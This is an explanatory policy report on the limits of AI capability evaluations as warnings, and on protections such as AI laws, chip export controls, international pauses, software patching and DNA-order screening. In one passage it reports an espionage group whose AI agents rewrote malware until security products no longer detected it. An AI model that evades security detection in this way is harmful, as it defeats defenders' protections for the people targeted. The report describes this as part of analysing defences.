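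Releasing a strong model can also shorten its lead, because rivals can train on its answers. By September, Anthropic hadn't seen anyone try this with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which weren't available to the general public. Limiting access may have protected part of the lead, but it didn't stop Z.ai from building a strong hacking model by August.

Developers don't always share what they learn. Anthropic, for example, redacted material on automated research. Some results also come out late, and METR's view of Anthropic's July models took 16 weeks to appear. If a warning about Mythos Preview's hacking had taken that long, defenders would have had just over two weeks before Z.ai's announcement.

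The last condition is that people believe the warning and can act on it. Karnofsky now thinks that METR's 2023 guide overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about risks. Even in 2026, according to Epoch AI, sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. Anthropic's partners were finding flaws in real products, which gave software makers a better reason to act than a test score. There is no such proof behind a warning about biological weapons, and Anthropic's own evidence on that danger was inconclusive for months.

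### Protections that don't depend on a developer's tests

Some protections could work against systems that nobody has tested, or whose tests nobody has published:

| Protection | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on every developer | In force in the EU and parts of the United States; China has no binding national rule on frontier risks | Developers outside the law's reach, or below its size limits, have no duties |
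| Oversight of computing power | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips | Developers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or need fewer of them |
| International agreement | No binding agreement limits the development of advanced models | Nobody has agreed what would trigger a limit or who would check it |
| Repairing software | Companies are using the best models to find flaws | Many users install repairs late, and attackers can trick people instead |
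| Screening DNA orders | Many large suppliers screen voluntarily | Some suppliers don't screen, and new designs may not match known threats |

Legal duties have at least made companies document their safety policies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. One of its reviewers still called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure tied them to release decisions. Illinois goes further and requires independent audits. Such laws can constrain a foreign company that wants local customers, but not one that publishes its model weights from abroad and has no local business to lose.

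Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make the best ones. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Just Security partly attributes the seven-month gap to this advantage. But export rules govern only who gets chips and don't require buyers to test anything. People also evade the rules through smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Next Web reports that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

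Even strict oversight of large training runs would miss most assembled systems. AgentFlow's search for browser flaws used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that would cost less than $100,000, which a company could easily spend on ordinary work.

An international agreement could in principle cover every developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they support the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None has promised to go first. China's government also calls for international coordination on loss of control, but in September its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures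 if the US government acted against Chinese companies over distillation. There is little evidence on whether a pause would hold, because nobody has tried one. A pause would probably depend on evaluations too, since the parties would need an agreed test for when a model had become too dangerous to develop further.

Repairing software flaws works against any attacker, no matter who built the attacker's model or how badly they tested it. Anthropic's partners have already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws to repair. But many users install repairs late, and some attacks don't need a software flaw. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that mainly got into email accounts by tricking people into approving a genuine sign-in. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Against such a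 group, staff training and stricter sign-in rules would help more than another software repair.

Screening DNA orders can stop someone from building a dangerous biological design. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group have done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI design tools to rewrite known toxins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After the software's makers updated it, it caught most of them. AI developers can help find such gaps before attackers do. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, included one on DNA screening. But better software can't stop orders placed with suppliers that don't use it.
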